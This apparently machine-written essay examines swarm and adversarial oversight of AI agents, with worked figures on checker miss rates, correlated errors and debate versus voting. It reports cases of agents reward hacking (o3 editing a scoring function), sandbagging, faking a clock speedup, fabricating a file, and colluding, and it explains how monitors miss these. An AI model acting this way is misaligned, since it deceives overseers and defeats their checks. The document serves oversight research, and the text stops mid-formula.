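# Swarm and adversarial governance of AI agents: mutual checking, assigned opposition and the risk of collusion

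## Two ways for AI agents to govern one another

Swarm governance and adversarial governance are two ways of using AI agents to oversee other AI agents. In swarm governance, many agents of similar standing check one another, with no single overseer. In adversarial governance, some agents are assigned to find fault with what other agents do or claim. Both attract interest because agents now produce more work than people can read.

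An agent here means an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and taking actions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how agents are usually built. Ordinary software runs a language model in a loop. The model plans a step, the software carries it out (for example, by running a command or opening a file), and the model reads the result. The loop repeats until the task is complete.

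Several agents form a team, or multi-agent system, when the actions of one can affect what another does or knows. If a company starts twenty copies of one agent, each copy counts as a separate agent because it works from its own record of the task. The principal is the person or organisation the agents work for and should answer to. If an agent hands part of its task to a helper, the helper should still act on the principal's authority, and should have no more of that authority than the agent that called it.

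Teams of this kind were still fairly rare in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups, and found many organisations with several agents but few that had deliberately connected them. The exception was coding tools, in which a lead agent already starts worker agents and gives them parts of the job.

Payment software is a good example because the field already separates some roles. The card industry's security rules, in the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 SAQ D for Merchants* (2024), require a review of custom code before release. If people do the review, the reviewer must not be the author, and management must approve the release. A release manager can give that approval if he or she neither wrote nor reviewed the code. The rules also permit automated review, but the requirement to separate author, reviewer and approver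 applies only to manual review, so a company that gives the work to agents must decide for itself how far to keep those roles apart.

Suppose a team of agents is preparing a change to a shop's refund system. When the connection to the bank times out, the new code sends the refund again. If the bank has already paid, the customer gets the money twice.

### Why human review falls behind

The obvious safeguard is to have a person review each action before an agent takes it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published by Anthropic, which makes that coding agent, reports that users approved 97% of its permission requests. Most of those actions were probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little. But Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and had each of them shown one clearly dangerous command partway through a session. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused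 it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more earlier requests. An automated check that judges each command before it runs blocked 89% of the same commands.

These numbers call for some caution, because Anthropic published them to explain why it was making the automated check the default, and the testers worked in a practice environment with nothing at stake, which may have made them careless. The gap is still very large. It also seems to depend on what people have to judge, since Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the agent's plans. People do push back when they can see the whole approach, but they approve small requests with little scrutiny after they have seen many of them. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems, and the refund change would surely be one.

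Careful reviewers also struggle when there is too much to read. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, describe an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into a hack that involved a swarm of agents. The agents left behind about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). METR's team spent roughly $400,000 on using AI to read them, and then had to question whether the AI's account was true. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, estimates that people can follow perhaps fewer than ten agents and would outlaw large swarms. That estimate is a judgement, not a measurement, but a figure in the thousands would be hard to defend.

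Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of automation also gradually wears down the skills an overseer needs, so having a person in the loop is no evidence of reliable oversight. Reid and colleagues call the general condition "oversight saturation". Their remedies include capping each reviewer's load and sending people only irreversible or high-impact actions. These seem sensible, but they work partly by leaving some actions without human review. Something else has to check those actions, and other agents are the main candidates.

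### A hierarchy, a swarm and an assigned opponent

The simplest way to use agents as overseers is a hierarchy, in which a lead agent hands out the work, collects the results and decides what happens next. A swarm removes the lead agent and replaces its judgement with a rule, such as a vote. An adversarial arrangement appoints a red-team agent, which is an agent assigned to attack a plan, product or claim in order to expose its faults, and leaves the decision to a judge, who may be a person or another agent. For the refund change, the three might look like this:

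| | Who looks for the fault | Who decides whether it matters | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | A testing agent, on the lead agent's orders | The lead agent | The lead agent, or a person above it |
| Swarm | Every agent that reads the change | The group, by a vote of (say) five out of seven | Any agent, by a temporary hold; the group, by its vote |
| Assigned opponent | The red-team agent | The judge | The judge; an open objection also holds the release |

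The hierarchy is fast and uses few resources, but everything in it depends on the lead agent. The testing agent may well notice the double refund and report it, but if the lead agent considers the case too rare to fix, the change still goes out. The person who approves it may have seen only the lead agent's summary.

In the swarm, one agent's poor judgement does less damage because six others have read the same code. The weakness is that all seven share a general duty to review the code, without any of them being specifically assigned to find problems. Each may see that the code does what its description promises and approve it.

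The red-team agent tries to get paid twice instead of judging whether the code looks right. It simulates a time-out just after the bank has paid, runs the new code and shows the second payment. The judge then has one specific claim to assess, which is much less work than reviewing the whole change, but the company now relies on one attacker's skill and one judge's verdict. Adversarial governance therefore keeps a little hierarchy, and in practice the forms mix. A swarm can appoint one of its members to object, and a lead agent can use a critic.

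None of these labels is standard. In *Agent swarms*, Defra, the British environment department, uses "swarm" for a system in which a central orchestrator directed three specialist agents, with a human approval step. By the definitions above, that is a hierarchy. Davenport uses the word for any large number of agents, and *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* uses it for coordinated bots that try to sway public opinion. "Adversarial" is ambiguous too, since in computer security it usually describes an attack by an outsider.

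### Madison's argument

Both models draw on an old idea about government, which is to divide power among several bodies so that each restrains the others. A famous defence of it is James Madison's *The Federalist 51* (1788), a newspaper essay in support of the proposed constitution of the United States. (Alexander Hamilton claimed authorship as well, but internal evidence favours Madison.)

Madison held that limits imposed from outside had proved inadequate, and that the parts of government would have to keep one another in their places. Each department therefore needs a will of its own. Its members should depend as little as possible on the other departments for their appointment and pay, because a judge whose salary is controlled by the legislature is independent in name only. They also need the "constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist encroachment. Madison wrote that "ambition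 must be made to counteract ambition". The design should tie the officeholder's own interest to the powers of the office, so that he will defend them whether or not he is a good man. Madison still regarded the people as the primary control on government, and called the other controls "auxiliary precautions".

So far this resembles adversarial governance. Later in the essay Madison considers two remedies for another danger, a majority that unites against a minority. One is a power independent of society, such as a hereditary ruler. He calls this a precarious security because such a power may side with the majority or turn on everyone, and much the same objection applies to a single overseer at the top of a hierarchy of agents. He prefers a society with so many separate interests that an unjust majority becomes very improbable. This is close to the reasoning behind a swarm, but the protection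 comes from the variety of interests, so a thousand copies of one model with the same instructions would be one faction in Madison's terms.

He was also wary of absolute vetoes, because the holder might lack the firmness to use one, or might abuse it in a crisis. Giving a checking agent the power to block a release carries both risks.

Reid and colleagues think that some human practices transfer to AI agents fairly easily, such as the separation of duties, under which no single actor can both start and approve a consequential action. Others are harder to transfer. Madison could assume that politicians were ambitious, but a company has to give its agents their motives through training and instructions, and may well give them all the same ones. Copies of an agent also share any flaw in its design. Dismissal and legal liability help keep employees honest, but they do not deter an agent whose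 identity may not outlast its task.

### The case for applying this to AI

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, appeal directly to the American founders. They criticise the dominant method of aligning a model, in which people rate its answers and training pushes it towards the answers they prefer. They liken this to a parent correcting a child and argue that one-to-one correction cannot scale to billions of agents. They want "institutional alignment", which puts as much effort into the roles and norms of agent institutions as into the agents. They argue that a courtroom works because judge, attorney and jury are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. In government, they want AI systems with distinct and explicit values to check one another. A labour department's system might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discriminatory effects,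 and a system in the judicial branch might examine whether the executive's risk assessments meet constitutional standards.

This short essay reports no trial of such an institution. Its evidence is the finding that reasoning models solve hard problems better when they simulate an argument among several points of view. That finding concerns accuracy inside one model, which is quite different from one system policing another. The courtroom comparison is also weaker than it seems, because it matters a good deal in court who fills the roles, which is why a judge with a stake in the case steps aside. If the same model plays judge, attorney and jury, clear role descriptions will not make the three independent. The proposal depends mainly on its demand for distinct values, and the essay does not explain how to produce them.

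Other writers have drawn on the same tradition. In *AgentCity* (2026), agents make the rules for each task, software carries them out and people adjudicate. Agents may set budgets and deadlines, but only people may change the standards for evaluating agents. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes a "Madisonian architecture" for balancing power among AI, people, states and enterprises. Both works do more to show the analogy's appeal than to test it.

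In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task humans routinely do, may first arrive as a "patchwork" of agents. These agents would not be general individually, but would pass each task to whichever of them had the right skill (K. Eric Drexler made a related proposal in 2019). Most safety methods instead assume that AGI will arrive as a single model, which its developer can test and correct. In the paper's example, a lead agent produces a financial report by asking one agent to search for news and company filings, another to extract the figures from the filings and another to analyse the trend with code, and then combining the results. None of the agents could have done the whole analysis alone. Cost also favours a patchwork, because the strongest model is too expensive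 for most tasks and businesses will buy cheaper specialists.

If that is right, tests of individual agents will miss the capability that matters, and safety measures would have to apply to the group. A patchwork may have no clear moment of arrival, and people may not recognise it. Tomašev and colleagues propose controlled markets for agents, with monitoring and several independent overseers authorised to intervene. They expect human sign-off to remain necessary for consequential decisions, but warn that a capable system could overwhelm or manipulate the people who sign off.

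The patchwork forecast is speculative, and some of the evidence for it is already out of date. Tomašev and colleagues put the limit for most models at software tasks that take people under three hours. METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, put the limit for public models at up to 27 hours. As single models become able to do more, there is less need for a patchwork. But the argument for designing safety around groups still holds, because it requires only that agents interact. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that errors tolerable in one agent can compound across a network, and that more and more safety proposals rely on several AI systems without treating their interaction as a problem in its own right.

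### What both models need

For a swarm or a red-team agent to stop the double refund, four conditions have to hold together. Madison's requirements anticipate most of them.

The checkers need to make different mistakes from the agent that wrote the code and from one another. Agents that share a model, training data or information tend to make the same mistakes, called correlated errors, and seven checkers with the same blind spot protect the shop little better than one. Anthropic's experiment hints that some dangerous commands may look harmless to both people and machines. The automated check let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers stopped only 6 of those, about 5%, compared with nearly 15% of the commands that the check blocked. This evidence is limited because six is a small count.

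Mutual checking requires an agent that sees a fault to report it. Reid and colleagues describe a case where this did not happen in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's model o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name instead of pointing out that there was no such list. Other agents took the file as proof, and four of them spent four days searching for the list while people kept telling them that it did not exist. Using models from different companies did not prevent the error.

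Checkers also need the power to act, which Madison called constitutional means. Reid and colleagues warn against reviewers who can approve but cannot meaningfully intervene. They would give reviewers the authority to stop an agent, revoke its tools and roll back its actions. In the refund case, the writing agent must not be able to lift the hold on the release.

Finally, the checkers must not side with the agents they check. Agents collude when they are supposed to check or compete with one another but instead act together against the principal's interest, and they can do this without an explicit agreement. Hammond and colleagues list collusion as a danger for adversarial safety schemes in particular. This condition is probably the hardest of the four to verify, because a red-team agent that finds the double refund and could block it but keeps quiet leaves the same record as one that found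 nothing.

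## What one checker catches and what many add

A checker is an agent that examines another agent's work, or the record of that work, and reports whether something is wrong. Its miss rate is the share of faulty work that it passes, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound work that it flags. Both rates matter because a checker that flags everything has a miss rate of zero. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) scores AI monitors on both, using 3,010 examples that pair misbehaviour with harmless conduct.

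### One checker reading agents' logs

Hall and Thompson, who described METR's $400,000 investigation, also measured how well single checkers perform. They took their logs from METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), which contains 10,919 records of agents working on software and research problems. People had reviewed 2,690 of these and found 1,014 harmless and 1,676 with some behaviour of concern.

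Most of the interest is in two behaviours, reward hacking and sandbagging. Reward hacking means getting a good score in a way the task does not allow. In one log, OpenAI's o3 had to build a system that solves a programming problem. It found that it shared a software library with the grader, and edited the scoring function so that every submission would pass. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming, for example by failing a test to hide a dangerous skill.

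METR used software to cut each log into chunks and repeat the first five messages in every chunk, so that the checker knew the task. The checker then gave a score from 0 to 10 and a reason. The operator of such a system has to pick a cut-off, and a lower one catches more misbehaviour but also flags more harmless logs. METR reported its results at a 5% false-alarm rate because it estimated that its staff could handle about that many false alarms during an evaluation. At that setting, its best checkers caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

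Hall and Thompson reran the test with two of the models METR had used (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). They kept METR's prompt almost unchanged and added a second set of logs in which agents had behaved riskily while working for real users. On METR's logs, again with a 5% false alarm rate, the strongest checkers caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

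Newer models probably don't explain the improvement on reward hacking. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, attributes a 98% catch rate to GPT-5, which was also METR's best checker. The difference may come from the choice of logs. METR had only 103 natural examples of reward hacking and warned that its estimates were noisy.

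The sandbagging figure rests on weaker evidence. METR searched its logs for natural cases and found none of the severe kinds, so it made some. It instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks and had another model edit mentions of that instruction out of the reasoning. The sabotage is obvious in many of the resulting logs. In one, the agent writes that it wants to sabotage the task and will make a deliberate mistake in its decryption. When METR hid the reasoning from the checkers, they caught less sandbagging but about as much reward hacking, because a faked failure can look just like a real one even though a rigged test leaves traces in the code.

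Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed only under certain conditions, and a second team tried to work out which ones but could not do so reliably. Methods that looked only at behaviour failed when a model imitated a weaker one well. The 80% figure therefore seems optimistic for an agent trying to hide its intentions, and METR itself advises against relying on logs to catch sandbagging.

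Checkers also miss things in plain view. One agent in METR's collection had to make a program run faster. It replaced the computer's clock with one that ran at a thousandth of the normal speed and left a comment in the code explaining the trick. OpenAI's o4-mini read the log, gave it a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

In all of these tests, the checker judges one log. Checkers do worse when they have to work out what happened across a whole group of agents. *How good are slop vestigators* (2026) tests models on auditing a message board used by agents, with 70% of the score for covering the important findings and 30% for the quality of the summary. The best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 51.5%.

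### What false alarms do to the reviewers

The rarer misbehaviour is, the larger the share of a checker's alarms that are false. If 100 of 10,000 logs contain misbehaviour, a checker that catches 80% of them with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag 80 bad logs and 495 harmless ones, or about six harmless logs for every real case. Reviewing them all at twenty minutes each would take one person nearly five working weeks. If only 10 of the 10,000 logs contain misbehaviour, the checker will catch 8 and still raise about 500 false alarms.

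OpenTools reports that the study had 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. At the rates above, this ratio would arise if 3 to 4% of logs contained misbehaviour, which is high for agents in ordinary use. METR warns against using the frequencies in its collection to estimate real ones, because it went looking for bad behaviour. A company with well-behaved agents should expect more false alarms per real catch, and its reviewers may start to dismiss real cases too, much as Claude Code's testers became less careful after fifty requests.

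Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every instance of bad behaviour, but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is, because an estimate can correct for false alarms without anyone having to identify which flags are false. If *t* is the catch rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *q* the share of logs that the checker flags, the true share of bad logs is (*q* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*). In the first example, the checker flags 5.75% of logs, and the formula gives (5.75 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 1%, which is correct.

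"Extremely useful" may be too generous when misbehaviour is rare. The method works much better for tracking a common problem, because a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can greatly distort the estimate of a rare one. If the company assumed a false-alarm rate of 5% and saw 5.75% of logs flagged, the actual share of bad logs would be 1.7% with a real false-alarm rate of 4.5%, and 0.3% with a real rate of 5.5%.

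### Five checkers instead of one

A natural response is to use more checkers. If each misses a fault with probability *m*, and their mistakes are independent, the probability that all *n* checkers miss it is *m*ⁿ. Five quite poor checkers that each miss 20% of faults would all miss only 0.032%, or about one fault in 3,000.

The result depends almost entirely on the word "independent". Suppose that for some faults the checkers all think alike, so that they either all catch the fault or all miss it. Let *c* be the probability that a given fault is of this kind. The chance that every checker misses it is then

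*c*·*m* + (1 − *c*)·*m*ⁿ

The first term covers the faults on which the checkers all succeed or all fail together, and the second covers the rest. With *m* = 0.2, *n* = 5 and *c* = 0.5, the miss rate is 10%, roughly 300 times the figure for independent checkers. Nearly all of that comes from the first term, which does not contain *n*. A second checker lowers the miss rate from 20% to 12%, a third lowers it to 10.4%, and no number of further checkers can bring it below 10%. Reducing *c* helps far more. Two checkers with *c* = 0.1 miss 5.6% of faults, fewer than a hundred checkers with *c* = 0.5.

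A group also needs a rule for combining its checkers' verdicts. The table compares three rules for five checkers, each of which catches 80% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound work. The last two columns assume that the checkers reason the same way on half of all cases, including sound work.

| Rule for stopping the work | Faults caught, independent | False alarms, independent | Faults caught, *c* = 0.5 | False alarms, *c* = 0.5 |
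|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker alone | 80% | 5% | 80% | 5% |
| Any one of five flags it | 99.97% | 23% | 90% | 14% |
| At least three of five flag it | 94% | 0.1% | 87% | 2.6% |
| All five flag it | 33% | almost none | 56% | 2.5% |

If the checkers are independent, the majority rule finds 94 of the 100 bad logs among the 10,000 and raises about 11 false alarms. Letting any single flag stop the work finds practically all 100, but raises some 2,240 false alarms. If the checkers share blind spots, the majority rule finds 87 and raises about 250 false alarms. That is still better than one checker, but the gain is much smaller and takes five times as much checking. Stricter votes miss even more faults. A swarm of seven independent checkers that needs five votes to declare a fault, as in the refund example, catches 85% of faults, hardly more than one of its members would alone.

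The argument for majorities goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose an odd number *n* of jurors vote on a question with one right and one wrong answer, and each juror is right with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is

*P* = Σ (*n* choose *k*) · *p*ᵏ · (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with *k* running from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

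where *k* is the number of jurors who are right. If *p* is above one half, *P* rises as the jury grows and approaches certainty. Jurors who are each right 60% of the time reach the right verdict 68% of the time in a jury of five, and about 98% of the time in a jury of 101. If *p* is below one half the theorem runs in reverse, and a larger jury is more reliably wrong.

People usually question the assumption of independence, and rightly. Jurors are not independent if they share a source of information, have heard one another's opinions or have agreed to protect a colleague. But the assumption that *p* is the same for every case also causes trouble. A catch rate of 80% is an average over easy and difficult faults. If each checker has only a 30% chance of noticing a certain subtle fault, a majority of five will catch it 16% of the time, less often than a single checker would. The rule that any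 one flag stops the work would catch it 83% of the time. The double refund looks like a fault of this kind, since a checker has to think of a payment that went through even though the connection failed. A company that worries mainly about subtle and expensive faults may have to use the one-flag rule and accept its false alarms.

### How alike the mistakes of different models are

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured something close to *c*. Simply counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because good models agree mostly by being right. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An older measure, error consistency, corrects for this:

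(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models agree on 91% of questions, the result is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. A result of 0 would mean that they agree no more often than chance, and 1 would mean that they always succeed and fail together. Goel and colleagues' measure has the same form, but it treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model assigns to every option instead of only its top choice.

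One study measured how similar the mistakes of 130 models were on two sets of multiple-choice questions. It sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this. The pattern was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, the kind people use to build agents. Using checkers from several companies therefore gives less protection than one would hope, and the protection may shrink as models improve.

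Better models can still make better checkers. The share of faults that everyone in a large group misses approaches *c*·*m*, and as models improve, *m* falls while *c* rises. If *m* fell from 20% to 5% and *c* rose from 0.5 to 0.9, that share would still fall from 10% to 4.5%. But adding a second or third checker helps less as models improve.

Another experiment in the same paper allows a rough estimate of that benefit. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on the answers of weaker ones, across 15 language tasks and 12 pairs of models. The weaker models were right 79.2% of the time. The strong models, when trained on the correct answers instead, were right 86.3% of the time. At least one of the two was right on 89.2% of questions, so both were wrong on 10.8%. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on about 3%. The formula above gives 10.8% when *c* is around 0.7,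 taking the strong model's error rate as *m* in the shared part. The estimate is rough because it averages over tasks of very different difficulty, and some of the shared "errors" may be mistakes in the answer key. It still suggests that 0.5 is not a pessimistic assumption for *c*.

These were small models answering fixed questions, and the 130 models in the comparison are now old. Mistakes might be more varied or more uniform when models read an agent's log or test a payment system. One reason to expect real checking to be harder than these tests suggest is that the agent that wrote the work is usually a language model too, and has probably removed the faults it could see. The remaining faults are the ones a similar checker is most likely to miss.

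Similarity also affects how models judge one another. Earlier studies found that language models favour their own outputs, and the usual remedy is to use a different model as the judge. Goel and colleagues tested that remedy with nine judges and 39 models on 8,707 questions. The judges decided whether each free-text answer was right without seeing the correct answer. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Some of this is legitimate, since better models also tend to resemble a good judge. But the link remained for all nine judges after controlling for accuracy (correlations between 0.35 and 0.65).

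In one example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, acting as judge, wrongly ranked a much smaller Qwen model above Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. It marked the small model right 71% of the time and Llama 67%, but when the two models answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, the small model got 41% right and Llama 51%. This bias can arise without any favoritism toward related models, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is marking will accept the wrong answer as correct.

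### Copies that make the same choice

Copies of one model are the extreme case. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several experiments in which agents behaved almost identically without being asked to. When 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same moment, 18 created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In several separate runs, agents that could write fiction on any subject gave their first story the same title. When each agent in a swarm was free to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

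A shared branch name does little harm, and it is not a mistake in the sense Goel and colleagues measured. But it shows how little agents' choices can vary even when nothing constrains them. Anthropic's explanation is that agents differ only in their model, the software around it and the information they have been given. If all three match, the agents will mostly do the same thing, and when one makes a bad decision many of the others probably will too. Anthropic expects more variety in practice, where agents will have different histories and will not all be Claude models.

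Anthropic also compared two ways of searching for security flaws in software, and here copies of the same model, Claude Mythos Preview, produced quite different results. In the first, separate agents each searched a part of the code assigned by Anthropic. In the second, 45 agents received the same instructions and a set of 15 open-source projects, shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. An arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was new and real. The separate agents found 21 flaws and the swarm found 266, with only 12 in common.

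The swarm's more than twelvefold lead in total findings overstates its advantage. It processed 27 million tokens, about four times the separate agents' 6.5 million. It could also search anywhere, and roughly half of its findings lay outside the core folders to which the separate agents had been directed. Within the core folders, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw.

The 12 shared flaws make up under 5% of the swarm's list but more than half of the separate agents' list, so the swarm rediscovered most of what those agents had found. Ecologists use this kind of overlap between two rounds of trapping to estimate the size of an animal population, and the same method can estimate the total number of flaws. If the swarm found about 133 flaws in the core folders and the two searches were independent, those folders contained about 133 × 21 / 12, or roughly 230 flaws, of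 which the two searches together had found about 140. The true number is higher if both searches tended to find the same easy flaws, which seems likely. Correlated errors leave more flaws undiscovered and also make the search look more complete than it was.

### Ways to make checkers differ

The obvious way to get different mistakes is to use different models. The results on similarity suggest that a second strong model from another company will help, though by less than its accuracy implies. A preliminary analysis by Goel and colleagues suggests that even a different internal architecture may not add much variety. A weaker model can still help, since the weaker models in the training experiment were right on about a fifth of the questions that the strong ones got wrong, but it should not get an equal vote. If one checker is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, and all three are independent,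 the majority is right 79% of the time, which is worse than trusting the best one alone.

The choice of models is also narrower than the range on sale. In Hall and Thompson's study, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to label the logs. Hall and Thompson suspected that a different prompt would have worked, but kept the one they had so that their comparison with METR would be fair. A company that uses models from several developers must also send its code to every developer and maintain a tested prompt for each model.

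Even checkers that are copies of one model can behave differently if they are given different information. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, studied agents that had to send jobs to one of two servers. In one test, nine jobs remained, and one server had room for six and the other for two. All nine agents saw the same evidence that the larger server was working again. With Claude Haiku 5.5, every agent chose that server in all 24 trials, so six jobs went through instead of the possible eight. The researchers then gave agents numbers without explaining their purpose. With two other models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, groups whose members had different numbers spread out over both servers and completed more jobs than groups whose members all had the same number.

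That result may not carry over to checking. Any difference between agents helps when the aim is to spread them out, but a random number gives a checker no information about refunds. It would be more useful to give one checker the code, another the test results and a third the bank's records. The drawback is that each checker sees less. The double refund might be invisible in the code alone and look like an ordinary customer payment in the bank's records, and only a checker with both could connect them.

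A checker that reads another agent's reasoning may also be swayed by it. Hall and Thompson quote METR's warning that GPT-5.6 Sol, when reading a log, would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent that had produced it. Withholding the reasoning should make a checker more independent, but METR's checkers needed it to catch much of the sandbagging. A reasonable compromise is to have one checker read everything and another see only the finished work, although this means paying for two.

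The third option is to give each checker a different task, so that one looks for payments that go out twice, another for people who gain access they should not have, and a third for lost records. Anthropic's search supports this to some extent, since the same model found different flaws when it had a fixed area to cover and when it could choose for itself. Assigning tasks also requires no second supplier. But it leaves fewer checkers looking for each kind of fault. If only one of five looks for double payments, the miss rate for that fault returns to 20%, and a majority vote would be pointless because the other four have no reason to flag it. A single flag therefore has to be enough, which brings back the 23% false-alarm rate.

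Anthropic's arbiter is one way to deal with those flags before they reach a person. If the arbiter also upholds 80% of real faults, wrongly upholds 5% of false ones, and is independent of the specialists, false alarms fall to about 1%. But it also dismisses a fifth of the real faults, so the double refund gets through 36% of the time. The arbiter should do better if a specialist can give it a working demonstration of the second payment.

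## What happens when the checkers talk to one another

Suppose seven checkers each read the refund change alone, and one objects. It seems sensible to let them discuss it before they vote, so that the objector can explain the double payment and the others can confirm it or point out a misreading. Papers usually call this multi-agent debate, but peer discussion is a clearer name because the agents revise their own answers without a judge.

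Each agent first answers alone. The agents then see one another's answers, often with the reasoning, and each keeps or changes its own. They may repeat this for several rounds, and the majority answer in the last round becomes the group's answer. The group could beat a single agent because of the discussion or simply because of the vote, so a fair test compares the group's final answer with a vote on the first answers.

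### Why discussion may add nothing to a vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) made that comparison in *Debate or Vote* and offered a theorem to explain the result. In their model, each agent keeps a tally of points for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the points. After each round, the agent adds one point to each answer for every agent that gave it, including itself.

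Take five agents that each start with six points for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so that each is right 60% of the time. In the first round, three give the right answer and two give the wrong one. Every agent's tally is now nine points to six, which is still 60%. With four right answers the share would have risen to 67%, and with only two it would have fallen to 53%. These changes cancel out, because agents that are right 60% of the time give three right answers out of five on average. In symbols,

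E[*p*ₜ₊₁ | tallies at round *t*] = *p*ₜ

where *p*ₜ is an agent's probability of giving the right answer at round *t*, and E is the expected value. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game.

Discussion therefore doesn't change the average agent's accuracy, whereas a majority vote is more accurate than the average agent, as in Condorcet's jury of five. In this example, one round of discussion before the vote slightly lowers the chance of a correct majority, from 68.3% to 67.5%, because an unlucky first round pulls all five toward the wrong answer.

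The theorem's proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it hears from, which is true of identical copies that all hear one another. The bigger assumption is that agents only count answers, so a correct proof from another agent counts the same as a confident guess. Real agents can read that proof, so the theorem is probably best understood as describing what happens when they don't use it.

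Choi and colleagues ran five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions, from arithmetic to medicine and formal logic. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent was right 72.1% of the time, a vote without discussion 76.9%, and the best of nine discussion formats 73.8%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. The agents' average accuracy barely changed from one round of discussion to the next, as the theorem predicts.

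The Qwen result is less clear than the averages suggest, because discussion's whole deficit against the vote comes from arithmetic and school mathematics. On the other five sets, the best discussion format equalled or slightly beat the vote. On arithmetic, the vote was right 99% of the time, but accuracy fell to 76% after two rounds of discussion and 67% after five, both below a single agent's 81%.

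The agents often had the right answer among them. When the researchers froze any agent that had reached it, so that its peers could no longer change its mind, Qwen's average rose to between 82% and 84%. No real system can do this, since it would have to know the answer already. More realistic versions, which nudged agents towards the majority's answer, reached 76.3% at best, no better than the plain vote.

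### When discussion does beat a vote

Hu and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem more favourable to discussion, using different assumptions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) presents it alongside the martingale result. The theorem assumes that each agent treats its peers' answers as evidence about a hidden concept behind the question. If at least one agent starts with an answer that fits the true concept better than it fits any false concept, the group's expected accuracy in the next round is higher than it would be without that answer. Under further conditions, discussion also beats a vote on the first answers.

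The first part of this result is weaker than it sounds, because it compares the group with one that lacks the good answer, not with the same group before it talked. The theorem also assumes that the agents' answers are independent once the concept is fixed, which is doubtful for copies of one model because their errors are correlated. Yoa and colleagues argue that the two theorems are compatible, which seems right. Discussion is neutral when right and wrong answers carry equal weight, and it helps when something gives the right ones more.

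Confidence is one possibility. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the points model so that confident answers count for more. They proved that belief in the right answer then tends to rise, if confident answers are more likely to be right. Language models tend to be overconfident, so the researchers trained two small models to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 and to use one another's scores.

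They also made the starting answers more varied by drawing ten and keeping the five that differed most. This raised the chance that at least one of the five was right from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. With both changes, discussion beat a vote in all eight comparisons for each model, by about two and a half points on average. The comparison favours discussion somewhat, because discussion had the benefit of ten initial answers and extra training.

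Another approach is to ask how much there is to gain. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, define "recoverable headroom" as the share of questions on which some agent has the right answer but the majority is wrong. The gain from discussion over a vote is then

*G* = *H*·*R* + *N*·*I* − *V*·*L*

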